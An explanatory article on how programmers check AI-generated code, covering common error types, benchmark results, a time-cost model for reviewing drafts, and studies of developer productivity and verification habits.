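# Checking AI-generated code: how programmers verify it, and why that decides where it is useful

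## Generated code and the ways it goes wrong

Generated code is program code written by a language model, which is software that produces text by prediction. Products such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. These models have become ordinary programming tools since 2022, but they make mistakes, so programmers who use them spend part of their time checking whether the code does what they want. They may run it, test it, read it, have other software review it, or occasionally prove mathematically that it is correct. The tools are useful when checking the code takes less effort than writing it would have.

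Code is a list of instructions in a formal language such as Python or C++. A computer carries out the instructions literally, so one wrong character can stop a program or change what it does while it keeps running.

### How a model writes code

A model works on tokens, which are words, fragments of words, or symbols such as a bracket. It uses the text so far to calculate how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The software picks a likely token, appends it, and repeats the calculation on the longer text. If the text so far is a request for a program, the likely continuation is a program. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) point out in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* that code suits this procedure well because it is highly structured and there is a lot of it to train on.

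Training has two broad stages. First, the model learns to predict enormous quantities of existing text, including public code. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, an automatic check scores the attempts, and training makes whatever scored well more likely. Companies that sell coding tools now do a lot of reinforcement learning. *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) describes how Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, applied it to the Chinese model Kimi K3. Kimi K3 had already gone through extensive reinforcement learning on programming, but the additional training still raised its scores by five to six points on many benchmarks.

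Training makes correct code more likely, and very likely for common tasks, but doesn't guarantee it. Generating a line of code doesn't run it, so to learn what the line does, someone has to run it or read it carefully enough to work that out.

### From autocomplete to agents

GitHub, the site where much of the world's software is developed, launched Copilot in June 2022. It was the first widely used coding assistant of its kind, and it worked as an autocomplete, suggesting the next few lines as the developer typed. ChatGPT followed in November 2022. Developers soon used chatbots to explain unfamiliar code, look for bugs and draft short pieces of code, which they copied into their own files by hand. In September 2023, Copilot and the code editor Cursor built chat into the editor, where the model had direct access to the project.

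Coding agents spread from early 2025. A coding agent is a language model that edits files, runs commands and reacts to the results over many steps. When a command fails, the surrounding software adds the error message to the model's input, so the model's next prediction takes it into account. At first a developer usually watched and approved edits. In May 2025 GitHub introduced an agent that works unattended and returns a finished proposal. Tools such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex now work either way, so the difference is mostly in how closely the developer supervises, as Demirer and colleagues note. Developers supervise least in vibe coding, where they build software with a model while paying little or no attention to the code.

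With each generation, models wrote more code before a person reviewed it. An autocomplete user reviews code a line at a time, while someone who leaves an agent running for an hour reviews a whole change without having watched it being made.

### One change, from request to release

Suppose a web shop charges €4.90 for shipping, and its owner wants orders of €50 or more to ship free. The shop's code is in a repository, which holds the project's files and their history. A developer opens an issue, an entry in the project's to-do list, and writes "Orders of €50 or more ship free." That sentence is the specification, the statement of what the code must do, and anyone can later judge the code against it.

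The developer assigns the issue to an agent. The agent starts on a machine in the cloud, finds the code that sets the shipping price, and edits it on a branch, a separate line of work that leaves everyone else's code alone. It runs the project's tests, small programs that run the code and compare the result with what the team expects. Then it records the edit as a commit, a bundle of related changes with a short description, which the team can reverse if need be. The edit itself looks like this:

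```diff
 def shipping(total):
-    return 4.90
+    return 0 if total >= 50 else 4.90
```

This is a diff, which marks removed lines with a minus and added lines with a plus. The new line gives 0 if the total is at least 50, and 4.90 otherwise.

Next the agent opens a pull request, a proposal to bring the change into the shared codebase. In code review, someone other than the author reads the diff and may ask for corrections. Once the reviewer is satisfied, the reviewer or a colleague merges the change into the main version. Later, the team packages the main version under a new version number as a release. The release gives customers the new shipping rule, along with any mistake in it that the tests and the reviewer missed. A mistake that passes every check and ends up in use is called an escaped error.

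### Errors that show and errors that hide

Mistakes in code differ a good deal in how they come to light. Some stop the program:

```python
import math
price = math.round(19.999, 2)
```

Python stops at the second line with an error because the model called `math.round`, a function that doesn't exist. The guess is sensible, since JavaScript has `Math.round` and Python has a `round` outside `math`. Errors like this are usually the easiest to deal with. They appear the first time the line runs, with a message that gives the location, and an agent that runs its own code will often fix them before a person sees them. But they can go unnoticed in a line that rarely runs, such as one that handles an unusual payment failure.

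Other code runs and gives the wrong result:

```python
def shipping(total):
    return 0 if total > 50 else 4.90
```

This differs from the correct version by a single equals sign. An €30 order is correctly charged for shipping and an €80 order correctly ships free, but a customer who spends exactly €50 is charged €4.90 too much. The code is valid Python, so it runs without an error message. It is wrong only relative to the specification, so only a comparison with the specification can reveal the error. Larger versions of the same failure occur in real projects. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes a bug in two parallel parts of a program, where the request mentions only one. An agent that fixes only that part has followed the request literally, but the program is still broken.

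Then there is code that gives the right results and is bad code all the same. It may be insecure:

```python
query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = '" + email + "'"
database.execute(query)
```

These lines look up a customer's orders by email address, and for every honest customer they work. A visitor who types `' OR '1'='1` in place of an address turns the search condition into one that is always true, and receives everybody's orders. Or the code may be slow:

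```python
for order in orders:
    order.customer = database.find_customer(order.customer_id)
```

The program queries the database once for each order, when one well-built query would be enough. Nobody notices this with ten orders, but with a hundred thousand the program makes a hundred thousand queries.

Code that is hard to maintain is the most difficult to spot, since nothing is wrong with it yet. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe an example from a C++ project. The task was to write a helper, `LOG_WARNING`, and to use it for every warning that the program prints. Claude Opus 4.8, at the time the highest-scoring model on their benchmark, consistently handled longer warnings in this fashion:

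```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "first line of the warning\n";
std::cerr << "second line of the warning\n";
```

The code sends the first line through the helper but sends the second directly to the place where the helper currently sends its output. The result on screen is identical to that of the proper version. But if someone later changes the helper to write warnings to a file, only the first line of each message will go there. Running the current program would never expose this problem, but a person who knows the project would object to the code on reading it.

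### How often current models err

The most informative late-2026 figures come from FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a method of scoring) that Cognition published on October 27, 2026. Many older coding benchmarks relied on tests alone. OpenAI abandoned the best known of them in February because some tests were flawed and answers had leaked into training data (*Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, 2026). FrontierCode's standard is whether the project's maintainer, the person who decides which changes to accept, would merge the code.

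More than 20 open-source developers built the tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. The instructions are deliberately short, so an agent has to infer the project's habits from its code, as a new human contributor would. For each task, the developers wrote a list of criteria. According to Lu and colleagues, these cover whether the change solves the problem, breaks anything else, passes the project's automatic style checks, touches only what it needs to, and is readable to other people, and whether the agent's own tests capture the desired behavior. Programs apply some of the criteria, and a language model judges others, such as readability. Some criteria are blockers, meaning a maintainer would refuse a change that failed them. An attempt scores zero if it fails any blocker, and otherwise scores the weighted share of the whole list that it satisfies.

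The October edition is harder than its predecessor, version 1.1. The model solutions alter 67% more files and 89% more lines on average, and there are 43% more blockers. Scores dropped as a result, from 54.6% to 45.5% for Claude Opus 5.5 and from 53.3% to 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra. Cognition's own SWE-2 fell from 50.0% to 23.9%, so the company probably didn't design the test to favor its product.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, with a score of 49.1%. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, gives the rivals' scores from Anthropic's comparison as 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 41.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The ranking is somewhat uncertain because Fable ran at a higher effort setting than Carbon, with more computation per task. At the maximum setting, Fable's average cost rose to $44.70 per task, but it scored lower than at the next setting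 down. Fable is still a strong model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new models took 30 hours to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check line by line.

The 49.1% score is the share of attempts that clear every blocker, multiplied by the average share of the criteria that those attempts satisfy. If the successful attempts satisfied 90% of the criteria on average, for example, about 55% of all attempts must have been successful. The true share of mergeable changes is therefore at least 49.1% and probably somewhat higher. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes in *FrontierCode 1.1*, its description of the earlier edition, that Cognition reports this pass rate separately.

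A zero doesn't mean that the program failed to work, either. The `LOG_WARNING` patch behaved correctly and still violated a blocker. The agent also works alone, with nobody to answer questions or point out mistakes, so the figure describes a first draft. The score doesn't measure how long a person would need to find and fix the fault, which might range from a minute to longer than writing the code from scratch.

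A model's error rate also depends on the task, so no single figure describes it. In Cognition's September comparison, GPT-6 Astra scored 89.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, and 57.9% on the much harder fourth edition of the benchmark. Models may do worse on private business software. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) used ten tasks, such as billing and tax calculation, from codebases licensed from companies. The best performer, Claude Fable 5.1, resolved 38.8%, but with so few tasks this is only a rough indication. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on Epoch AI's own work, which goes beyond programming, and none met the standard that the group sets for its employees.

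All these scores call for some caution. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that nobody should trust a leaderboard without an audit trail, meaning published evidence that the tasks and their grading are sound. When FrontierCode first appeared, Lu and colleagues said they had no plans to publish its tasks, to keep the answers out of training data. That is a good reason, but it leaves outsiders to take the grading largely on trust. Still, only large grading errors would change the broad result, because every leading model scores far below perfect.

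Human programmers make mistakes too. For 80% of the tasks in FrontierCode 2.0, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change the project had merged, and its reviews often found subtle cases that the original had missed. An AI agent found a security hole in one merged change. But a person who writes a change thinks it through and can explain it to a colleague, while someone who receives a finished change from an agent starts without that understanding. On work as demanding as FrontierCode's, up to half of the agent's changes would not be fit to merge, and the bad ones can look just like the good ones. Sorting them takes up time that the tool is supposed to save the programmer.

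## When checking a draft costs less than writing the code

Programmers can run code, unlike most other things that a language model writes. Many developers had told Simon Willison, a software engineer who blogs about working with language models, that they lost confidence in the tool after it invented a function or a whole library. In *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes*, Willison (2025) replied that these are the least harmful inventions a model can produce, because running the code exposes them at once, as with the call to `math.round`.

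Willison writes that with code "you get a powerful form of fact checking for free." Invented facts in prose are harder to catch. If a model adds a prize to the biography of someone who never won it, the sentence looks just like the true ones around it, and a reader has to become suspicious, find a source and compare the two.

Programmers can catch only some mistakes without extra effort, since the shipping rule with the missing equals sign runs without an error. Willison thinks the real risk is mistakes that the language's own tools don't catch immediately, and he says these happen all the time. Generated code usually has sensible names and convincing comments, which can lull a programmer into skipping further checks, so he insists on also trying the code by hand. That takes time, and whether it is worthwhile depends on how long the code would have taken to write.

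### The arithmetic of a draft

A simple calculation uses four quantities. W is the time a programmer needs to write and check the code by hand. G is the time to prompt the model and wait for the result, V is the time to check one attempt, and p is the chance that an attempt is right. We assume for now that the check is perfect and that p stays the same however many attempts have failed.

A programmer who keeps asking until an attempt passes will need 1/p attempts on average, which is two if half the attempts are right and four if a quarter are. Each attempt takes G + V, so the whole job takes (G + V)/p on average.

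A less patient programmer makes one attempt and writes the code by hand if it fails. The attempt always takes G + V, and writing by hand adds W in a fraction 1 − p of cases, so the average is G + V + (1 − p)W.

Both approaches beat writing by hand under exactly the same condition:

p > (G + V)/W

For retrying, (G + V)/p < W rearranges to G + V < pW. For a single attempt, subtracting (1 − p)W from both sides of G + V + (1 − p)W < W gives the same condition. An attempt that takes a quarter as much work as writing the code by hand has to succeed more than a quarter of the time to be worthwhile.

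Suppose that the job takes an hour by hand, prompting and waiting take five minutes, and half of all attempts are right. The outcome then depends on the checking time:

| | V = 10 minutes | V = 40 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate needed to break even | 25% | 75% |
| Retrying until an attempt is right | 30 minutes | 90 minutes |
| One attempt, then by hand if it fails | 45 minutes | 75 minutes |
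| If every attempt were right | 15 minutes | 45 minutes |

The language model is equally good in both columns, but a programmer who retries saves half an hour when the check is short and loses half an hour when it is long.

The bottom row shows the best case. Even if p is 1, the programmer doesn't know that in advance and still has to prompt, wait and check, so the work can go at most W/(G + V) times as fast as by hand. That is four times as fast with the ten-minute check and only 1.33 times with the forty-minute one. A model that is wrong half the time but whose work takes ten minutes to check is therefore faster (30 minutes in total) than a flawless model whose work takes forty minutes to check (45 minutes in total).

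The table also shows when to give up. Retrying is better than stopping after one attempt whenever p is above the break-even rate. Below that rate, both lose time, but stopping after one attempt loses less.

In the autocomplete era, *When to Show a Suggestion?* (2023) proposed that Copilot should display a suggestion only if verifying and editing it would probably take less time than writing the code. The same comparison applies to an agent's draft, which may run to hundreds of lines instead of one or two.

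*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), which isn't specifically about programming, calculates how much time AI drafts save when an expert has to review them. It uses times from GDPval, a set of professional tasks that OpenAI published in 2025. An expert needed 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a draft. GPT-5 produced a draft in about 4.5 minutes, and graders preferred it to the expert's own work 39% of the time. An expert who tries one draft, and does the task by hand if the draft isn't good enough, is 1.12 times as fast as one working without the model. Requesting new drafts until one is good enough makes the expert 1.39 times as fast. A better model would improve both figures, but as long as a person reviews every draft, the speedup can't exceed about 3.6 times unless review gets faster. OpenAI's announcement of GDPval described models as roughly a hundred times faster than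 experts, but that figure covers only the model's own working time.

For code, p varies a lot with the work. It was around a half on FrontierCode's demanding tasks. *Between the Commits* (2026), a study of long sessions in a codebase written entirely by AI, reports a higher figure for everyday proposals. Two AI scorers each judged about 80% of some 700 proposed fixes to be sound, and human judges agreed with 93% of the verdicts they compared. At p = 0.8, the job in the table takes 19 minutes with the ten-minute check. With the forty-minute check it takes 56 minutes, which saves less than four minutes compared with writing the code.

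### When the check misses errors

No practical check catches everything. Suppose the ten-minute check has a catch rate of 0.9, meaning that it detects 90% of wrong attempts. Out of 100 attempts, all 50 right ones pass, and so do 5 of the 50 wrong ones, for a total of 55. Getting an attempt that passes therefore takes 1.8 tries on average, or about 27 minutes, and 9% of the attempts that pass are wrong.

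The worse check looks faster, at 27 minutes per accepted result instead of 30, because the programmer stops early when a wrong attempt passes. Doing eleven jobs by hand takes 660 minutes. With the model, getting eleven accepted results takes twenty attempts at 15 minutes each, or 300 minutes. That saves six hours, but on average one of the eleven results contains an undetected error. If dealing with that error takes more than six hours, using the model takes longer overall than writing the code by hand.

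Whether six hours is a lot depends on where the code will be used. Someone who notices a wrong shipping charge on the first day can correct it in minutes, but a search box that shows every customer's orders to a stranger can cost far more than the whole project.

Unit tests (tests of small pieces of a program) and AI judges both let some incorrect solutions pass, so generating solutions until one passes doesn't guarantee correct code. The harder the task is for the model, the larger the share of accepted solutions that are wrong. If only one attempt in ten is right and the check passes one wrong attempt in ten, then out of 100 attempts, 10 are right and 9 of the 90 wrong ones pass. Nearly half of the accepted solutions are then wrong. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) investigates this problem.

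A programmer can check for longer. Lijo treats checking as a search in which each additional period of equal length catches the same share of the remaining errors. If ten minutes of checking catches 90% of errors, twenty minutes catches 99%. In the example, the extra ten minutes would raise the average time to acceptance from 27 minutes to about 50 and cut the share of wrong results from 9% to 1%. The extra checking is worthwhile if a missed error would waste more than about four and a half hours.

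Lijo then asks how long a worker should check a draft if any error found can be repaired. Let t be the average time it takes to find an error, L the loss from an error that escapes, and R the time it takes to repair one found in time, all in minutes. Checking is worthwhile only if the model's error rate is above t/(L − R). With t = 5, L = 600 and R = 10, that threshold is 0.85%. If the error rate is higher, the worker should check until the chance of letting an error through has fallen to 0.85%, whatever it was at the start. By this formula, a worker should spend about 20 minutes checking a draft if the model is wrong half the time, and 9 minutes if it is wrong 5% of the time.

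Lijo concludes from this that a better model makes the work faster but the result no more reliable, because the worker responds by checking less. Reliability improves only when the model becomes so good that checking is no longer worth the effort. The exact result depends on the assumption about how searching works, and when Lijo tried other assumptions, it held only roughly or not at all.

In all of those variations, a worker who overrates the model checks too little, finishes sooner and lets more errors through. With the same numbers, someone who believes that a frequently wrong model is ten times as reliable as it is finishes about 12 minutes sooner but loses 33 minutes in total once the time lost to errors is counted.

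### What the simple version leaves out

The assumption most likely to mislead is that attempts are independent. A model that misunderstands a request may well misunderstand it again. In the extreme case, it always succeeds on half of the tasks and always fails on the other half. Then p is still 0.5 on average, but a programmer who keeps retrying a task from the second half will never finish. The single-attempt formula still gives 45 minutes with the ten-minute check, because it doesn't include a second attempt. In practice it makes sense to retry a few times and then stop. A retry can also be more likely to succeed than the original attempt if the programmer has clarified the request or the model now has an error message to work from.

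The calculation also assumes that programmers throw away every faulty draft, but they often keep part of one. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real users' sessions with coding agents, 59.4% of the code that agents produced ended up in the users' commits. The agents rewrote the rest or the users discarded it. If repairing a bad draft takes 20 minutes and starting over takes 60, one attempt and a repair take 25 minutes on average with the short check. With the 40-minute check, the average is 55 minutes, a small saving instead of a loss.

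A bad draft can also take less time to check than a good one. Suppose every wrong attempt crashed within a minute of being run. A failure would take six minutes including the prompt, a success would still take fifteen, and the average time for retrying would drop from 30 minutes to 21. The fact check Willison describes would therefore save nine minutes in this example. Many wrong attempts don't crash, so the real saving is smaller.

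So far the calculation has assumed that hand-written code contains no errors, which favors the programmer. If 5% of it contains an error that escapes, only the difference between 9% and 5% counts against the model, and the time lost per error at which the saving disappears rises from six hours to more than thirteen. If the programmer's own escaped errors reach 9%, the model saves time without adding errors. Lijo recommends reporting this ratio, the time saved divided by the additional errors, so that readers can compare it with the time they would lose to an error.

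Finally, G counts as lost time, which made sense when developers watched an autocomplete tool work. Someone who works on something else while an agent runs loses only the time it takes to write the prompt and return to the task. V doesn't shrink this way, because two drafts that finish together still need two checks. If everyone on a team generates more code, the team can run out of reviewers.

### Where the time goes in practice

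Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues made an early attempt to measure checking time in *Reading Between the Lines* (2022). They gave 21 programmers short coding tasks with the August 2022 version of Copilot. Immediately afterward, each participant watched a recording of the session and labeled what they had been doing from moment to moment. Participants spent 22.4% of their time checking suggestions, more than on any other activity, and 14% writing new code. Checking and editing suggestions together took 34.3%.

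Programmers did much of their checking later than one would infer from the software's logs. They often accepted a suggestion to see it in color or to get an idea of the next few lines, and read it properly afterward. For suggestions accepted this way, counting the later reading raised the average checking time from about 3 seconds to 15. Programmers later edited 53% of these suggestions, compared with 18% of those they had verified first.

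These figures describe an old autocomplete tool, and 11 of the 21 participants had never used it before. The study also had no group working without Copilot, so it shows how much time checking took but not whether using Copilot was worth that time.

The best-known evidence for that comparison is a randomized trial by METR, a non-profit that studies what AI systems can do. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. These mature projects averaged over a million lines of code and had high standards for contributions. The developers listed real tasks they already wanted to do and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A random draw with even odds then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI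 was allowed, most used the editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The developers completed 246 tasks, and the tasks where they were allowed to use AI took 19% longer. Beforehand, they expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterward, they still believed AI had cut their time by 20%.

The conditions were very unfavorable to using drafts. W was small relative to the difficulty of the work because the developers knew their code so well. The chance of an acceptable draft was low because much of what a good change had to respect was not written down. For example, one developer explained that a line had to stay for backward compatibility, which was information the model didn't have. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the generations. If each generation had been a complete attempt at a task, using the model would have saved time on average only if prompting, waiting and checking together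 took less than 44% of the time needed to write the code by hand. This is only a rough guide, because a generation in Cursor is often just one step of a task.

Becker and colleagues also found moderate evidence that AI slowed developers down more on the kinds of task they knew best. Some developers found it very useful on unfamiliar tasks. One was using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when someone commits code) for the first time, and estimated that the work would have taken three more hours without AI. In an earlier experiment, programmers wrote a simple web server and were shown the automatic tests it had to pass. Those using Copilot finished in 56% less time. The tests made the code very easy to check, and the models' training data probably included many similar servers.

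Other work took more time than reading generated code, however. Three quarters of the METR developers said they read every line of it, and 56% said they often had to make major changes. Yet in METR's usable, labeled screen recordings of tasks where AI was allowed, they spent only about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output, and 4% waiting for it. They spent less time writing code and searching for information, but the time saved went into prompting, reviewing, waiting and somewhat more idling. The 9% probably understates V, since testing and debugging were labeled separately and would have included trying out generated code. Some time also went into failed attempts. One developer spent at least an hour on a task with AI, then reverted everything and wrote it without AI.

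The developers kept using a tool that slowed them down, even though they were free to ignore it. The simple calculation can't explain this, because someone who knew the true values of p and V would have stopped and lost almost no time. These developers evidently overestimated the benefit. Their predictions weren't entirely wrong, though, since AI didn't slow them down on the tasks where they had expected it to save the most time.

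METR's 95% confidence interval for the 19% slowdown runs from 2% to 39%. When Lijo reanalyzed the data with a method better suited to a group of only 16 people, the interval just included zero. Comparing total hours instead of typical times gives a slowdown of 24%. Each task was done only once, either with or without AI, so the data are compatible with AI having helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks.

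### METR's newer data, and a confusing minus sign

The models in that trial are well over a year and a half old. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. In results published in February, METR (2026) estimated "a speedup of -18%" for the returning developers and of −4% for the new ones.

When METR reports a negative speedup, it means that tasks took less time with AI, although the term literally describes a slowdown. Becker and colleagues had defined their measure as the time with AI divided by the time without it, minus one, so +19% means that tasks took 19% longer and −18% means that they took 18% less time. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) confirms this reading by describing the new data as suggesting that recent models cause "material acceleration."

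Accounts differ on how to interpret the number. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, objected to posts that announced an 18% productivity boost, noting that METR considers the data too compromised to rely on. This is a fair objection to the posts' confidence, but not to the direction of the estimate. (An 18% cut in time would mean 22% more work per hour.) TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reads negative values as speedups, as METR intends, and calculates a time saving of about 6% across the whole sample.

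These results don't establish how large the gain was, or even that there was one. The interval for returning developers runs from 38% less time to 9% more, and the interval for new developers from 15% less to 9% more. METR worries more that some developers and tasks are missing from the data. More developers now refuse to do half of their work without AI, so the most enthusiastic users stayed away. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting anything that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. The experiment was therefore losing the tasks that AI helps with most, where W is largest compared with G + V.

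METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, then found it hard to say how long the task had taken. METR concludes that the true speedup is probably larger than its estimates, but that the data are only very weak evidence of how large it is.

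TFD checked the remaining tasks for signs of the missing benefit. AI cut the time by about 12% on tasks where developers had predicted it would save at least an hour, compared with 5% on the others. One would expect a difference in this direction if the most promising tasks had dropped out, but this one is small, and TFD gives no measure of its uncertainty.

METR has also tried an approach that doesn't require anyone to work without AI. Its *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used 5,305 transcripts of sessions in which seven METR technical staff worked with Claude Code in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful work in each session. Dividing this estimate by the time the staff actually spent gave a time-savings factor of between 1.5 and 13.

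The note treats these figures as a soft upper limit on the real gain. The language model tended to estimate longer times than people did, the sessions left out work that staff chose to do without AI, and some of the work was worth doing only because AI reduced the effort. In a small sample from one person, work that wouldn't otherwise have been done made up about 47% of the estimated time. The analysis also counted a ten-minute period as working time only if the person had typed a message during it, so it would have missed most of a long check in which someone read a diff without typing.

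The person with the largest savings ran more than two agents at once on average. This fits the calculation, because waiting for one agent wastes little time if another draft is ready to check. But running several agents may not have caused the savings, since that person may differ from the others in many other ways.

Leaving more of the work to AI doesn't necessarily save time, either. In *SWE-chat*, the median session took 5.5 minutes per 100 lines committed when the user and the agent collaborated, 7.6 when only the human's code was committed, and 10.7 in what the study classes as vibe coding. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the sessions involved different tasks, lines of code are a poor measure of value, and the figures omit any work before or after the session.

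### "It would have been faster to write it myself"

Many programmers object that if they have to review every line these tools write, they might as well write the code themselves. In the terms used above, they are saying that V is nearly as large as W. Willison replied in March 2025 that such programmers have put too little effort into learning to read and review other people's code, and that they should practice.

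He has a point, because V depends on the reader as well as the code and falls with practice. The METR recordings also give little support to the idea that reading takes as long as writing, since the developers spent such a small share of their time reading.

But practice reduces W as well. Someone who knows a codebase well can both review and write a change quickly, and the calculation depends on the ratio between the two times. The METR developers had plenty of the skill that Willison recommends, averaging 1,500 commits to their projects, and AI still slowed them down. A programmer who already knows which three lines to write may well write them faster than they can understand someone else's thirty. For that person the complaint is correct, and more practice at reading won't necessarily change that.

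Willison's habits have since moved away from his reply. By October 2025, he suspected that a key skill with coding agents was knowing when not to review every line closely, an idea he called deeply uncomfortable (Willison, 2025). In May 2026, he admitted in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like* that he no longer read every line even of code he put into production (Willison, 2026). If he asks Claude Code for a routine piece of a web service, with tests and documentation, he expects it to be right. He compares this to using a service built by another team in a large company, whose code he wouldn't read unless something went wrong.

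He also sees that the comparison is weak because an agent, unlike a team, has no reputation to lose. Each time unread code turns out to be fine, he becomes a little more likely to trust the agent when its code isn't. This is the overrating of the model that Lijo warns about in the calculation, and it is hard for him to notice because the work does go faster.

In August, Willison (2026) wrote that the important skill is verifying with confidence that an agent has made a change correctly, and that reading every line is only one way to do it. This answers the complaint better than telling people to practice, because V no longer has to be the time needed to read the whole diff. A set of tests that runs in a minute can make V very small, although its catch rate depends on whether anyone thought to test an order of exactly €50.

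## What experienced programmers do with generated code

Experienced programmers seldom rely on a single check. They ask for a little code at a time, run it or look at the result on screen, and usually also read the diff if they know the codebase. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (Huang, Reyna and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most detailed studies of these habits. The researchers watched 13 developers work with coding agents and surveyed 99 others between August and October 2025.

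### Thirteen developers at work

All 13 programmers had worked professionally for at least three years, and more than half for at least nine. Each brought a task from work or a side project, such as a login system or a faulty data pipeline, and worked on it with their usual tools for 45 minutes while thinking aloud. A half-hour interview followed.

The developers kept their requests small. The average number of steps an agent carried out per prompt ranged from 1.0 to 5.0 across developers, with a median of 1.8. Two developers had drawn up plans of 70 and 71 steps with an agent's help, but never let it carry out more than six steps at once. Another described a whole feature, listed the steps for building it, and ended the prompt with "Please do just step 1 now."

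The developers checked the results in several ways:

| Main way of checking | Developers | Of these, reviewed the diffs |
|---|---|---|
| Using the program and looking at the screen | 5 | 2 |
| Running tests by typing commands | 5 | 5 |
| Reading the diff alone | 2 | 2 |
| No generated code to check | 1 | – |

Nine developers reviewed every change the agent made, and Huang and colleagues describe all nine as working within their own field. When they found a problem, five told the agent to fix it, which kept the conversation up to date with the code. The other four fixed it by hand, and one of them thought this would save time because he wouldn't have to explain everything again later.

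Three developers were working on something unfamiliar. They told the agent what they needed and let it decide how to build it. They didn't necessarily read the code, but they closely watched what the agent was doing and how the program behaved. Two refused to let the agent install extra software packages, and the third tracked down a fault with a debugger, a tool that pauses a running program so the developer can inspect it. The thirteenth developer was reorganizing code he didn't know well. He wrote the changes himself and had the agent explain how the system fitted together.

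The split between the nine and the three makes sense given how long checking takes. Newcomers to a codebase read a change slowly and may miss what doesn't belong, so trying the program out tells them more for the time spent. But three people is a very small sample, and all three were building or repairing something whose results they could see on a screen, which may explain their habit just as well. The paper is also inconsistent about one of the nine, whose task it elsewhere lists as outside that person's expertise.

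Huang and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they conclude that professional developers don't vibe code. Developers who leave most of the code unread come fairly close to it, even if they supervise the agent carefully. The developers in the study also knew that researchers were watching, and people probably check more thoroughly while explaining their work to an observer.

The survey has a different bias. The researchers were asking how to use agents well, so they wanted people who liked AI, and the answers don't describe programmers in general. They emailed 4,141 people who had recently contributed to or shown interest in certain GitHub projects, many of them AI coding tools. Of these, 249 replied, and 99 responses were usable. Even these enthusiasts reported having to modify the agent's code about half the time.

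### Older and newer evidence

Programmers were already using most of these checks in the autocomplete era. Barke, James and Polikarpova (2022), in *Grounded Copilot*, watched 20 programmers, mostly from universities, solve tasks with Copilot. When the programmers checked a suggestion deliberately, they did it in four ways:

- examining the code
- running it
- relying on static analysis, in which software inspects code without running it
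- looking up the documentation

One participant never ran his code because he trusted the Rust compiler, which enforces strict rules about what kind of data can go where.

Programmers also used a much faster check, which Barke and colleagues call pattern matching. When they already knew what the next few lines should look like, they scanned the suggestion for the expected function names or loops and accepted or rejected it within seconds. They worked this way after splitting the task into small, well-understood pieces, a habit that therefore predates coding agents.

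Programmers doing unfamiliar work seem to have changed how they check generated code. Copilot users examined the code more carefully than usual, whereas the three developers doing unfamiliar work in 2025 mostly watched what the program did. The amount of code is probably the reason, since a Copilot suggestion was usually short enough to study, but an agent can change many files before anyone looks.

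*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. To review generated code, 63% compared it with the requirements, 56% inspected the diff and 53% tried to understand the approach behind the change. Fewer relied on automated tests (38%), another developer (21%) or another AI tool (12%).

About half (52%) said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, but 69% agreed that reading line by line can't keep up with the amount that agents produce. At least a fifth of the sample must therefore be in both groups.

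Agents often ask permission before running a command or opening a file. Even among programmers who reviewed generated code carefully, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The figure for everyone else was 67%, too small a difference to mean much. Reviewing the diff afterward can miss the damage from these actions, because a diff shows only changes to the code. It may look fine even if a command deleted a customer database.

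Like the earlier survey, this one isn't representative. The researchers recruited participants through social media and a paid survey site, and discarded nearly two thirds of the submissions as incomplete, rushed or otherwise suspect. About a third of those who remained were freelance or independent developers.

### Researchers mostly run the code

Scientists who write their own programs check generated code differently. O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, analyzed 527 written accounts from the summer of 2025, nearly all by researchers in the United States. Each account described one task, how the researcher used an AI tool for it, and how they decided the result was acceptable. The team could classify 506 of the accounts.

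Researchers most often checked the code by running it, which they mentioned in 52.8% of these accounts. They inspected the output in 22.5%, read the code in 19.4% and looked at a plot or other picture in 16.2%. They mentioned automated tests in only 2.8% and asking another person to look in 2.0%. Many accounts included more than one check.

These figures are minimums, because people may have done checks they didn't write down. The team also counted "I tested it" as running the code unless the account clearly referred to a set of tests. In the same survey, 28.7% said they used unit tests about half the time or more, ten times the share who mentioned tests in their account. Some may have left the tests out of a short answer, and others may test their main programs but not a quick job done with ChatGPT.

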